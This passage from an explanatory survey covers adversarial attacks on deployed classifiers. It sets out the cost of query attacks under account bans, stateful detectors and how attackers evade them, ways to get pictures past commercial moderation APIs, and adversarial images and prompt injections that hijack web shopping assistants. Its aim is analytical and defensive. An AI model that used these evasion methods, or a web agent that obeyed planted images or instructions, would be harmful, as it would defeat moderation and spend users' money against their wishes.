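The most demanding test counted each refusal as 1,000 units against a total budget of 250,000, which allowed the attacker at most 250 refusals. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 23.72 in its original form and 12.28 with both changes. The best of the adapted attacks reached about 5.7, or roughly 4 brightness steps for each pixel value if spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image. These results come from research networks, not deployed filters.

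### Can an attacker afford 79 refusals?

Sites publish little about their penalties, but Debenedetti and colleagues found some figures. Meta, which owns Facebook, said that seven violations of its rules led to a one-day ban on posting and ten to a 30-day ban, and that further violations put the account at risk. X suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers took to mean five to ten. Since a site refuses about half the queries in a standard attack, Salmani and colleagues estimate that X would suspend an attacker after about 20 posts.

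If an attacker changes accounts after every seven refusals, the ordinary RayS attack on the commercial detector would take 25 accounts, and the version with scans would take 12. An attacker willing to wait out the one-day bans could use each account for ten refusals and would need only eight accounts for the version with scans. Accounts are for sale, so the bans mainly add expense and effort. If an account cost $5, the 12 accounts would cost $60, while the 311 queries would cost about 31 cents at AWS's price. That might be acceptable for a fraudulent advertisement that will run for weeks, but hardly for a picture that the site will remove the next day. The attacker would also have to repeat the process for every new picture.

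The relative cost of a refusal is also uncertain. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a refusal costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an accepted upload, assuming an attack can last several days. X's limits suggest a lower ratio for an attack that has to finish in one day, because an account that can publish 2,400 posts and survive five to ten violations gets 240 to 480 posts per violation. At that ratio, the two-stage scan is the best of the three search methods.

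A site can make attacks harder by suspending accounts sooner, but this would also punish people whose harmless pictures the filter refuses. Facebook lets users upload 1,000 photographs to an album. If its filter wrongly refused 1 per cent of them and every refusal counted as a violation, a full album would produce about ten violations and a 30-day ban. A site can avoid this by having people check refused pictures before it penalises anyone, which costs money, or by tolerating several refusals, which gives the attacker more queries.

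Attackers can reduce the penalty by using surrogate models, because preparing a picture on them causes no refusals. In tests by Juuti and colleagues, combining surrogates with occasional queries took a median of 11 to 14 queries on research networks. Even if a filter refused all but the last query, two accounts would be enough under Meta's rules. Training an imitation of the site's filter is less attractive, because the attacker needs the filter's answers on both forbidden and harmless pictures.

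An attacker can also avoid the penalty by querying the same model elsewhere, if it is available. The commercial detector in the RayS test charged the same for every query, because its customers normally send it sexual content to check. An attacker who knows which company supplies a site's filter could run the whole search through that company for less than a dollar and upload only the finished picture. The site might still reject the picture because of its own threshold and image processing, but correcting for them should take far fewer refusals than running the whole search on the site. Penalties therefore give more protection to a site that trains its own filter than to one that rents a filter anyone can use.

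Counting accounts this way assumes that the site treats each one as a separate user. But all 12 would be uploading slightly different versions of the same picture, so a site that compared uploads across accounts could suspend them together.

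## Detecting an attack from its sequence of queries

A service can compare each new picture with earlier ones and look for signs that someone is searching for a picture the model will misclassify. This is called stateful detection because the service has to remember past queries. The network stays the same, and the service doesn't have to decide whether any single picture is adversarial, which has proved very difficult.

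### Why an attack leaves a trace

Query-based attacks such as NES and HopSkipJump measure the effect of small changes, so they have to send many nearly identical pictures. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The average distance between one query and the next was 20 to 380 times smaller than the average distance between two randomly chosen photographs.

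Ordinary users can also submit nearly identical pictures, such as successive frames of a video. But unlike video frames, an attacker's queries depend on the classifier's earlier answers. An attack therefore tends to produce a cluster of queries around one picture, then a step in the direction that looked promising, then another cluster.

### From fingerprint to response

Stateful detectors differ in their details but follow the same steps:

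1. Reduce each incoming picture to a short fingerprint, so that nearly identical pictures get similar fingerprints. Comparing the pictures themselves is too slow. Li, Shan and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one picture of 224 by 224 pixels with a million others.

2. Compare the fingerprint with stored ones.

3. Raise an alarm if the similarity passes a threshold.

4. Respond by closing the account, returning misleading answers or refusing to answer.

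A looser threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of fingerprints. Changing the threshold can't raise the detection rate above these limits.

How much a false alarm harms a user depends on how the service responds. Closing the account is harsh on an innocent user and does little to stop an attacker with spare accounts. Giving misleading answers takes extra computation, and the service must avoid giving a correct one by accident. Li, Shan and colleagues prefer just to refuse the suspicious query, so an innocent user loses only one answer. On an upload form, this would mean holding the picture back, because publishing it would show the attacker that the filter allowed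 it.

### Comparing queries within one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first detector of this kind. It keeps a separate record for each account. An encoder, E, turns each picture into 256 numbers, and its training teaches it to give similar numbers to a picture and to slightly rotated, shifted or brightened versions of it. The detector finds the 50 earlier queries x₁ to x₅₀ from the same account that are closest to the new query x, and raises an alarm if

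(1/50) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖ < τ.

The researchers set the threshold τ so that if one user sent the whole CIFAR-10 training set, 0.1 per cent of the images would cause an alarm. They then ran two targeted label-only attacks. On average, Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and caused 288 alarms, while label-only NES took 325,200 queries and caused 6,377. Both attacks caused one alarm for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible, because the detector clears an account's record after each alarm and needs 50 earlier queries for a comparison.

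If an account sent pictures for 100 hours at the maximum rate Google Cloud then allowed, storing them would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 cents a month. But the search for neighbours slows down as the record grows. Li, Shan and colleagues found that with a million small pictures in one shared record, searching for a new picture's neighbours would take about 240 times as long as classifying it.

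CIFAR-10 consists mostly of unrelated pictures, so the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how often harmless near-duplicates would trigger an alarm. Ten similar holiday photographs are too few to trigger one, but a customer who submits a video frame by frame probably would, because the encoder learned to treat slightly shifted or brighter pictures as the same.

This detector needs 51 queries, so it is also redundant on a site that suspends users after a few refusals. Even the stealthier version of RayS would collect seven refusals within about 30 queries. The detector is more useful to a labelling service, which has no reason to penalise any particular label.

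### Blacklight's shared store

Blacklight compares each picture with recent queries from all accounts. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely. A value x between 0 and 255 becomes

⌊((x + s) mod 255) / 50⌋,

where s is a secret random number, chosen separately for each position in the picture. This leaves six possible levels. Blacklight then lines up all the values in one long row and slides a window of 50 values along it, which gives 150,479 overlapping segments for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. It scrambles each segment with a one-way hash function and keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match those of any one earlier query, it flags the new picture.

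Fifty hashes are enough because they act as a random sample of the segments, and two pictures with the same segments produce the same sample. If two pictures share two thirds of their segments, about two thirds of their hashes will match.

In an NES pair with σ = 0.001, for example, the two copies differ by about 0.4 brightness steps in each pixel value. The rounding levels are 50 steps wide, so each value has about a 0.8 per cent chance of rounding to different levels in the two copies. The chance that all 50 rounded values in a segment match between the copies is 0.992⁵⁰, or 67 per cent. About 33 of the 50 hashes should therefore match, which is enough to raise an alarm.

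Blacklight detected every attack in the 2022 tests. On ImageNet, it detected seven of the attacks after an average of 2 to 8 queries, and Boundary Attack after an average of 42. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, HopSkipJump succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

Looking up hashes in a table takes almost the same time however many images are stored. An earlier version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) puts the storage at about 2 gigabytes per million queries. Facebook's moderation systems were said to process 300 million images each day, and fingerprints of that many images, at 1,600 bytes each, would take up 480 gigabytes. The researchers suggest emptying the store every day or two.

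The false-alarm rate depends heavily on what people upload. On four standard test collections, Blacklight flagged less than 0.1 per cent of pictures. Li, Shan and colleagues also downloaded 80,000 photographs from Flickr for each of 20 search terms and removed duplicates. Blacklight flagged from 0.03 per cent of the photographs for "fly" to 1.01 per cent for "snail". An ordinary perceptual hash, a fingerprint that sites use to recognise altered copies of known pictures, flagged more than 10 per cent of the Flickr photographs and 67 per cent of frames in a video collection.

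But Blacklight also has trouble with video. When another team fed it the frames of 100 randomly chosen videos of faces, it flagged 31.68 per cent. A detector with a shared store also compares queries from different users, so recompressed copies of a popular meme could look like successive steps of an attack.

### Judging the pattern of many queries

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate attacks from video by examining how many queries are connected. Its detector stores a fingerprint of each query, made up of hashes, and links the query to the most similar earlier one unless even that match is weak. The strength of a link is the share of hashes the two queries have in common. An attack gradually builds one large group of linked queries, while most ordinary pictures remain alone or join small groups.

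The detector scores each group by adding up the strengths of its links. For example, 30 queries whose links each have a strength of 0.9 score about 26, while two pictures that happen to share a fifth of their hashes score 0.2. A statistical test called Grubbs's test then checks whether the highest score, Y, is too far from the average Ȳ to be chance. It calculates

G = (Y − Ȳ) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. A small neural network examines the shape of the suspicious groups and dismisses those that don't resemble an attack.

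In tests with one attack query for every 99 ordinary ones, the method flagged 96 per cent of attack queries and 0.04 per cent of ordinary pictures. It flagged 0.23 per cent of the video frames.

| Detector | What it stores | What it compares | Ordinary pictures flagged | Video frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-based | 256 numbers per query, separately for each account | Average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | 0.1% (set in advance) | – |
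| Blacklight | 50 hashes per query, for all accounts together | Matches with any one earlier query | Under 0.1% on test collections, up to 1.01% on Flickr | 31.68% |
| Query provenance analysis | Hashes and at most one link per query, for all accounts together | Total similarity and shape of a group | 0.04% | 0.23% |

Even with the extra analysis, the method took about 15 milliseconds per ImageNet picture on a large server and was 3 to 11 times as fast as Blacklight across the four collections. It keeps only the 20 most suspicious groups in memory, moves the rest to disk, and deletes everything after 24 hours.

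Blacklight did much worse in these tests than in its developers' own. On ImageNet it flagged 3 per cent of the queries from Boundary Attack, compared with 95 per cent in the developers' 2022 tests. This may be because the 2022 attacks aimed at a chosen label, while this one was untargeted. The untargeted case is the relevant one for an upload filter. Query provenance analysis flagged 99 per cent, but its neural network had been trained on examples of the same six attacks, so it may do less well against an unfamiliar one.

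Waiting for a pattern to form also delays detection. Query provenance analysis needed 20 queries on average to detect an attack, while Blacklight needed 5. An attack such as DPAttack, which fooled commercial labellers with about 20 queries, may be finished before provenance analysis detects it. Blacklight has a better chance against short attacks. In the 2020 version, it still detected between 31 and 100 per cent of attacks, depending on the attack, when its developers kept only 10 evenly spaced queries from each. A service therefore has to choose between a detector that is triggered by a single pair of similar pictures, and so often mistakes video for an attack, and one that tolerates video but misses the shortest attacks.

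### Testing whether the scores depend on each other

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposed a method with two phases. The first looks for similar pictures, much as Blacklight does, but with a looser threshold and more secret randomness. It shifts the pixel values by a secret amount before rounding, randomly rounds some of them up, and compares randomly selected segments. An outsider who knows the method still can't calculate which pictures will count as similar.

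The looser threshold lets through many innocent near-duplicates, which the second phase is meant to remove. When a group reaches 15 similar queries, the detector takes the label the model gave the first query and lists the model's score for that label on every query in the group, in order of arrival. During an attack this score tends to drift, because each query builds on the last. In a series of similar but unrelated pictures, it should go up and down at random. This also works against label-only attacks, because the operator can see the scores even when the attacker can't.

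The researchers use the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for dependence over time. It calculates

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ² / (n − k),

where n is the number of scores, ρₖ is the correlation between scores that are k places apart, and the sum runs over the distances being checked. A large Q is unlikely if the scores are independent. Lee and colleagues raise an alarm when the probability of such a large value is below 2.5 per cent. With 15 scores, and checking only immediate neighbours, a correlation of about 0.53 would be enough.

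In the main test, the first 50 queries from each of 20 attacks were hidden among about 7,000 harmless images, including 2,000 stills from camera footage. The test was repeated with five kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The table shows the average results for ImageNet.

| Detector | Share of attack queries flagged | Share of harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 0.91 | 0.42 |
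| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Two-phase method | 1.00 | 0.06 |

On CIFAR-10, the two-phase method flagged all the attack queries and no harmless ones. The 0.06 is an average over the five attacks, and the worst case was 0.09. The comparison with 0.42 flatters the new method somewhat, because tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms altogether, but at the price of missing nearly half of the attack queries. (The paper also describes the false alarm rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, which is a different quantity. The share of harmless queries flagged fits the results better.)

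In a second test, the researchers judged whole sequences of 50 queries. The two-phase method caught all 100 attacks on each collection and flagged none of the 300 harmless sequences, which consisted of random pictures, noisy copies of one picture, and successive camera stills. Blacklight's default settings flagged 190 of the 300 on ImageNet.

The camera stills matter because the scores for real footage can also drift. In a film of a sunset, they would probably change steadily as the light fades. None of the 100 camera sequences caused an alarm, but they came from only a few kinds of footage. Innocent users also react to a filter's answers. They might crop a refused holiday photograph and try again, though few would do so 15 times.

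### A million ordinary sequences a day

Suppose a service receives a million ordinary query sequences a day and its detector wrongly flags 6 per cent of them, or 60,000. Reviewing each false alarm for one minute would take 1,000 hours a day, which is the work of 125 people on eight-hour shifts.

Nearly all of that work would be wasted. If N ordinary sequences and A attacks arrive each day, and the detector flags a share f of the ordinary ones and a share d of the attacks, the proportion of alarms that are real is

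A·d / (A·d + N·f).

The table assumes 100 attacks a day, all of them detected.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 420,000 | 0.02% |
| 6% | 60,000 | 0.17% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

At a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent, only about one alarm in 600 would be real, even though the detector never misses an attack. Cutting the rate from 42 to 6 per cent is a large improvement in the laboratory, but the service would need another 600-fold reduction before half of its alarms were real.

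The 6 per cent figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because it applies to single queries rather than sequences and more than a quarter of the harmless images in that test were camera stills. Most people's uploads would never reach the second phase. But the test on whole sequences can't rule out a serious problem. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless sequences would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 300, and that rate would mean 10,000 false alarms a day.

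Tests with a high proportion of attacks make detectors look more reliable than they would be in use. In the trials of query provenance analysis, where 1 per cent of queries came from attacks, 88 per cent of Blacklight's alarms for NES on ImageNet were correct. If only one query in 10,000 came from an attack, about 7 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

A service can tolerate many false alarms if its response is mild. It could delay 60,000 answers by a few minutes and annoy only some users, but it could not reasonably close 60,000 accounts a day. An upload filter refuses a large share of an attacker's queries, and these detectors don't use that information. Comparing new uploads only with pictures the filter has refused should remove most false alarms caused by birthday videos and holiday albums, though none of these teams tested this.

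### What the record of queries misses

Attackers who adapt to a detector have defeated earlier designs. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 78 per cent of the time against Blacklight, compared with 4 per cent against query provenance analysis.

An attacker can get past a detector that examines each account separately by using several accounts. In one example from Li, Shan and colleagues, the account-based detector stopped only six of an attack's 328 queries because the attacker moved to a new account after each alarm. Chen, Carlini and Wagner accept this and measure their detector by the number of accounts an attacker has to buy. Storing queries from all accounts together removes the advantage of extra accounts, but a site's own store can't record a search that the attacker runs through the filter's supplier. The supplier could notice the search,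 but its customers also send it video frames and other near-duplicates for legitimate reasons.

An attacker who prepares a picture entirely on a surrogate model leaves no sequence of queries to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest combining their detector with a network trained on adversarial examples from several other models. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the error rate on pictures from a simple transfer attack from 73.8 to 14.4 per cent. It also raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent, a serious drawback for a service whose users are mostly honest.

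The detectors are also designed for an attacker who wants to get one particular picture past the model. An attacker who will accept any mistake can submit unrelated pictures until the model gets one wrong. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's classifier was 92 per cent accurate, so this would take about 13 attempts. A spammer with thousands of different forbidden pictures could similarly submit them until one is accepted, although refusals would still count against the account.

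Finally, the operator can't record queries that an attacker runs on their own copy of the model, as with Chrome's phishing classifier. An attacker who wants to train an imitation of a model that runs on a server must query it, and a detector called PRADA looks for such queries by checking whether the distances between an account's queries follow the bell curve typical of ordinary use. But PRADA also examines one account at a time, and once the imitation is trained, the attacker can continue searching for adversarial inputs offline.

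## Deployment scenarios: upload filters, identity checks and web assistants

An attack that works in the laboratory can still be useless against a real application if nobody gains from it or a simpler trick does the same job. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* grew out of a security evaluation of a widely deployed product, and it recommends looking at the whole system instead of the network alone. Six questions help to judge whether a scenario is realistic:

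1. Who gains if the model is wrong?
2. What does the attacker see: the model itself, its scores, a decision or nothing?
3. How many tries does the attacker get?
4. What does a failed try cost?
5. What must the input still do after the attacker has changed it?
6. Is there an easier way to reach the same goal?

### Upload filters

Someone who uploads a forbidden picture needs only one version of it to pass the filter, and that version can look damaged as long as viewers can tell what it shows. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) measured how much damage it took to get pictures past the detection services of Baidu, Google, Alibaba, AWS and Microsoft Azure. They collected 100 pornographic pictures, 100 violent ones and 100 of politicians, which three of the services could also flag.

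Many of the pictures passed the detectors without any attack. Azure recognised only 54 of the 100 pornographic pictures, and Google rated only 30 of the 100 violent ones as likely or very likely to be violent. The researchers attacked only the pictures that a detector had caught.

The researchers first tried five ordinary edits that require no knowledge of the model: adding random noise, converting the picture to greyscale, converting it to pure black and white, scattering black and white dots over it, and brightening it. For every detector, at least one edit succeeded about 100 per cent of the time, but only because the researchers kept adding dots or brightness until the picture passed. Dots on a tenth of the pixels got all the pornographic pictures past Google, AWS and Azure, while Baidu and Alibaba required more. Brightening often ruined the picture. Pure black and white hid much of the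 pornographic content but left politicians easy to recognise, so its usefulness to an attacker could depend on the type of picture. Greyscale does little harm to a picture, and it got 84 per cent of the violent pictures past Baidu but none of the pornographic ones.

Three more elaborate attacks used a segmentation network, which divides a picture into objects, to find the person or face, and changed only the pixels inside it. The first altered up to 2,000 of them. The second tested 50 pixels separately, changed the ten that lowered the detector's score most, and repeated the process. The third painted over the whole person in the average background colour, then restored as many pixels as it could without triggering the detector.

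The success rate of over 90 per cent in the paper's abstract is a best case for these attacks. Results ranged from 8 per cent, for altered pixels against Google's violence detector, to 100 per cent, for the pixel-by-pixel search against Baidu's. Alibaba's pornography detector stopped most attempts by all three attacks. The two attacks that relied on feedback needed a median of 50 to 1,710 queries, depending on the detector, and free quotas covered all of them. The pixel-by-pixel search would be a poor choice on a site that penalises users for refused uploads, because its first 50 queries are nearly identical to the forbidden original.

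The researchers sent lossless files directly to the detectors, not through a website, and noted that JPEG compression hindered some attacks. They also tested a median filter, which removes isolated dots by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The filter cut the success rate of scattered dots against AWS's pornography detector from 100 to 8 per cent and stopped the pixel-by-pixel search altogether. The dots still succeeded every time against Google's and Azure's pornography detectors, because the researchers could add more of them.

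These services have changed since 2019, but uploaders can use methods other than nearly invisible perturbations, such as the high-dynamic-range files that Shen and colleagues used against commercial moderation services in 2026.

Upload filters are a realistic target, and some of the most practical attacks on them are crude. A carefully optimised perturbation is worth the effort mainly when the picture has to look professional, as in a fraudulent advertisement, and the attacker can do most of the search for it off the site.

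### Remote identity checks

A bank that opens accounts online may ask an applicant to photograph an identity card and then take a selfie or a short video. Fooling this check can be lucrative, but a query attack is difficult because the applicant usually learns only whether the check succeeded and gets few tries. Each failure may also leave the bank with a picture of the fraudster's face. Katzir and Elovici's wanted traveller has much the same problem.

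Live capture makes an attack harder because the bank's app takes the picture itself, so the applicant can't upload a file with chosen pixel values. They would have to print the perturbation or wear it, and it would have to work despite changes in lighting, angle and camera.

In an injection attack, fraudsters get around live capture by replacing the camera's output with a prepared video. But anyone who can do this can send a video of the victim's face, and then has little need for a perturbation. The face-matching network may correctly recognise the victim, but the check still fails because the victim was never in front of the camera.

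MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an attack on an identity check in Shanghai. Two people bought face photographs and personal data, turned the photographs into moving videos, and used modified phones to feed the videos to the local tax system's face-recognition check. They then issued invoices through a shell company. The scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

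In another case in the catalogue, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. To pass identity checks by the company ID.me, he used forged driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, and wore the matching wig for each selfie. He needed no fake video because the software correctly matched his face in the selfie to his face on the licence.

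Neither fraud involved an adversarial example in the sense used here. Small perturbations could still help someone who injects a fake video, if the service also runs a network to detect artificial faces. The attacker would control every pixel, so live capture would no longer protect the service, but they would still have few tries and would probably depend on a surrogate model. Fraudsters have made millions without adversarial examples, but we can't tell from known incidents how often attackers use them, because a perturbation that worked might never be discovered.

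### Ad blockers that look at the page

Ordinary ad blockers use lists of web addresses and pieces of page code that belong to advertisements. Publishers change their code to escape the lists, and the people who maintain the lists respond. A perceptual ad blocker is meant to end this contest by detecting what people see, such as the word "Sponsored" or the advertisement itself.

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, attacked seven visual ad detectors. One came from Percival, which built a small network into the part of the browser that renders images. Another imitated Sentinel, an unreleased tool for finding ads in screenshots of whole pages, made by the developers of Adblock Plus.

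Visual ad blockers fit the usual laboratory assumptions unusually well. Publishers and advertising networks have a reason to evade them because they earn money when people see advertisements. The blocker runs in the visitor's browser, so they can download a copy and test it as often as they like, as someone building a phishing page can with Chrome's classifier. If an attempt fails, one advertisement goes unseen. Even the limit on visible changes is realistic, because neither advertisers nor readers would accept obvious speckle. The blocker has to decide almost instantly on an ordinary computer, and each false alarm hides part of the page. Tramèr and colleagues call this "essentially the worst threat model for visual classifiers".

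Changes of 2/255 to 4/255 per pixel value were enough for a 100 per cent success rate against the networks that examined one part of a page at a time. A simpler detector looked for the logo that marks many advertisements by comparing small fingerprints of pictures. Speckle didn't affect it, but adding up to three transparent rows or columns to the logo did.

The detector that read whole screenshots was harder to attack, because nobody controls the whole screenshot. A publisher can't alter an advertisement that another company loads into the page, and the advertising network can't alter the page around it. Neither knows in advance what the other will show. The researchers therefore looked for a single perturbation, δ, that would work on many pages. The detector proposes 10,647 boxes on each screenshot and reports those with a confidence above a threshold τ of 0.5, so they minimised

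Σₓ Σ_b max(conf_b(x ⊙ δ) − (τ − κ), 0).

Here x runs over 200 screenshots of news sites, b runs over the boxes, x ⊙ δ is the screenshot with the perturbation applied to the part the attacker controls, and κ is a safety margin. A box adds nothing to the sum once its confidence is safely below the threshold, so the search concentrates on the boxes that would still be reported.

The result was a 20-kilobyte pattern that a publisher could repeat across a page at 99 per cent transparency. On 20 screenshots from sites that the search hadn't used, it hid every advertisement from the detector, which had missed 6 of the 30 even without an attack. A perturbation that an advertising network could apply to all its advertisements on BBC pages had a success rate of 95 per cent. (The paper's text gives 100 per cent for this attack, but its table of results gives 95.)

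The same method can make the detector flag content that isn't advertising. A publisher could add a harmless-looking footer and check whether it disappears, which would reveal that the visitor uses a blocker. This worked on 19 of 20 pages. The researchers also showed that a picture posted by one Facebook user could make the detector block a different user's post. The network uses the entire screenshot to place each box, so a picture in one part of the page can affect detection in another.

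The easier way to evade an ad blocker depends on how the blocker works. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote their paper, Facebook was repeatedly rewriting the code behind its "Sponsored" label. The label looked the same to visitors, but blockers that searched the code for it stopped finding it. As long as this works, a publisher has no reason to optimise pixels. Adversarial examples become attractive once the blocker ignores the code and judges only the rendered page. The paper shows that publishers could use adversarial examples, but the behaviour it documents on real sites is code rewriting.

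### Assistants that read and act on web pages

A web assistant visits pages and clicks, types or buys on a user's behalf. An attack on it involves a third party, such as a seller who gains by supplying a product photograph that leads the assistant to buy the wrong product with the user's money.

A seller who alters a product photograph to mislead web assistants can't see which assistant a shopper uses or what the shopper asked for. But the seller can test the photograph on open models at home for as long as they like, and once posted, it reaches every assistant that visits the page. If the attack fails, the shopper just buys something else. The photograph must still look normal to human customers, and it must work wherever the shop places it and whatever products appear next to it.

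That last requirement is difficult to meet because of how assistants choose what to click. Many take a screenshot and label each element they could click. The model answers in free text, perhaps explaining that it should click element 21 because it matches the request. Ordinary software then extracts the command and discards the explanation. If the shop rearranges its products, the photograph that was element 21 may become element 14, and an attack that makes the model answer "21" will select a competitor's product.

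Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, dealt with this by preparing each picture on many rearranged versions of the page and updating the label each time. They also traced which words of the model's answer reach the browser and optimised only those. This shortened the target from an average of 88 tokens (the word pieces a language model produces) to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4 to 91.9 per cent.

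The researchers ran 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a simulated shop, with white-box access to the models and a perturbation bound of 16/255. On the public sites, they swapped in the altered picture locally in their own browser, so no real shop or customer received it. They included only tasks in which the assistant had chosen a different item without the attack, so each success was a changed decision. In full runs, one of the assistants bought or booked the attacker's item in 86.9 per cent of cases.

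The 91.9 per cent success rate applies to page arrangements that the researchers had used to prepare the pictures. On new arrangements, success fell by only 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points. Switching to a different model family reduced success far more. Pictures prepared on one model succeeded 81 to 94 per cent of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5 to 23.8 per cent on models from other families.

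Reported success rates also depend on how an experiment defines success. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier attack that succeeded 67 per cent of the time while changing less than 5 per cent of a page's pixels. When Han and colleagues adapted that attack to their own tasks and counted only clicks on the attacker's item, it succeeded 9 to 16 per cent of the time.

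### Drawing the model's attention to a product

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, avoided the problem of changing labels and positions by not aiming at any particular answer. Models of this kind compute attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word of the output. Their attack changes the product photograph to increase the average of

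log(A_product / A_screen),

where A_product is the total attention weight on that photograph and A_screen is the total on the whole screenshot. The average covers different positions on the page and different competing products. If nearly all the visual attention goes to one product, the model has little information on which to prefer another.

In a mock shop with five products per page, an attack with a perturbation bound of 8/255 raised the rate at which four open models chose the target product from 20.7 to 83.7 per cent. The attack worked almost as well on three of four models that other developers had derived from the attacked ones, but its success rate fell by 37 to 46 percentage points on the fourth. On a mock booking site with eight listings, where each picture took up less of the screen, the attack raised the average success rate from 11.2 to 50.5 per cent.

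The altered photograph shifted the choices of two closed models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, by at most a few percentage points compared with unaltered pictures, even though the researchers had prepared it using three open models at once.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) reports more success against closed models, though older ones. The user asked for the cheapest item, and the attacker wanted to sell the expensive one. The attack altered the expensive item's picture so that the image encoder's representation of it resembled that of cheap goods, to weaken the connection between the picture and the item's price. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the expensive item in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent without an attack.

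This test was easier for the attacker. Each page had only two items, the model made a single choice, and the attacker knew the layout of the screenshot. Seip and Hein's attacker faced five products in unknown positions. The models and methods also differed, so it is unclear from the two papers how well these attacks transfer to closed assistants.

Closed models can misread altered pictures. The tests by Jia and colleagues showed this for models released in 2026, and *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) reports that changes of at most 8/255 altered how GPT-4o interpreted images in 65.8 per cent of cases. But making a model mistake a cat for a dog is different from making it choose one shirt over four others.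 A seller also needs the assistant to recognise the product correctly, or it won't match the shopper's request.

A seller can benefit from an attack with a success rate so low that a researcher might regard it as a near failure. If an assistant normally chooses each of five products 20 per cent of the time, a photograph that raises the rate for one seller's product to 30 per cent increases that seller's sales through the assistant by half.

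### Altered pictures or plain instructions

An attacker could also just write an instruction to the assistant on the page. Three of the papers compared the two approaches.

| Test | Altered picture | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, open models | 85–96% | 5–10% (instruction in the page's text) |
| Seip and Hein, open models | 83.7% | 35.5% ("Choose this product" on the picture) |
| Qian and Kang, one assistant with an open model | 82% | 32% ("Best Deal" on the picture) |
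| Qian and Kang, three closed models | 35–41% | 13–19% ("Best Deal" on the picture) |

Altered pictures outperformed text in every comparison, but the comparisons favoured the pictures. The researchers had optimised the pictures over many steps, usually against the same model they then attacked, while the text was a stock phrase or a fixed template.

Convincing text can work about as well as the best altered pictures, and it requires no access to the model's weights. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups that looked like routine website notices but led somewhere harmful. Two undefended assistants built on the same small open model carried out the harmful action in 89.3 and 92.0 per cent of runs.

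The choice between text and altered pixels therefore depends largely on what the attacker can put on the page. Someone who controls an advertising slot or part of the site can show a readable message, and has little reason to spend hours adjusting pixel values. A seller on a large marketplace may control only a product photograph, and human shoppers would notice "Choose this product" written across it. Altering the photograph's pixels could be the better option for that seller.

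The evidence on attacks against leading closed models is much more extensive for text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that AI agents would read. To succeed, participants had to cause a harmful action and usually also keep it out of the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

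These percentages can't be compared directly with those for pictures, because they include every failed draft and only 8 of the 41 scenarios involved an assistant operating a screen. The researchers consider their results an upper bound, because participants saw more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker would. Even so, a success rate of 0.5 per cent, or one in 200 attempts, isn't much protection if attempts are free and the attacker can reuse the one that worked.

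### What protects the user

Defences against written instructions do little against altered pictures. Han and colleagues tested their attack against three defences designed for earlier attacks on web assistants, and it still succeeded 86.5 to 91.9 per cent of the time. The page contained no suspicious text, and clicking on a product is normal behaviour for a shopping assistant.

Compressing the product pictures as JPEG files at quality 75 reduced success only to 75.2 per cent. The same compression had weakened Ran and Zhao's click-misdirection attack far more, under the same bound. Han and colleagues' pictures may withstand compression better because they had to work on many versions of a page. Strong random noise cut success to 45.7 per cent, but the assistant then completed only 58.5 per cent of ordinary tasks that it had always completed before. Giving every element a new random label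 at each step lowered success from 93.8 to 11.7 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary tasks fell to 15.9 per cent, so the attack failed mostly because the assistant no longer worked properly.

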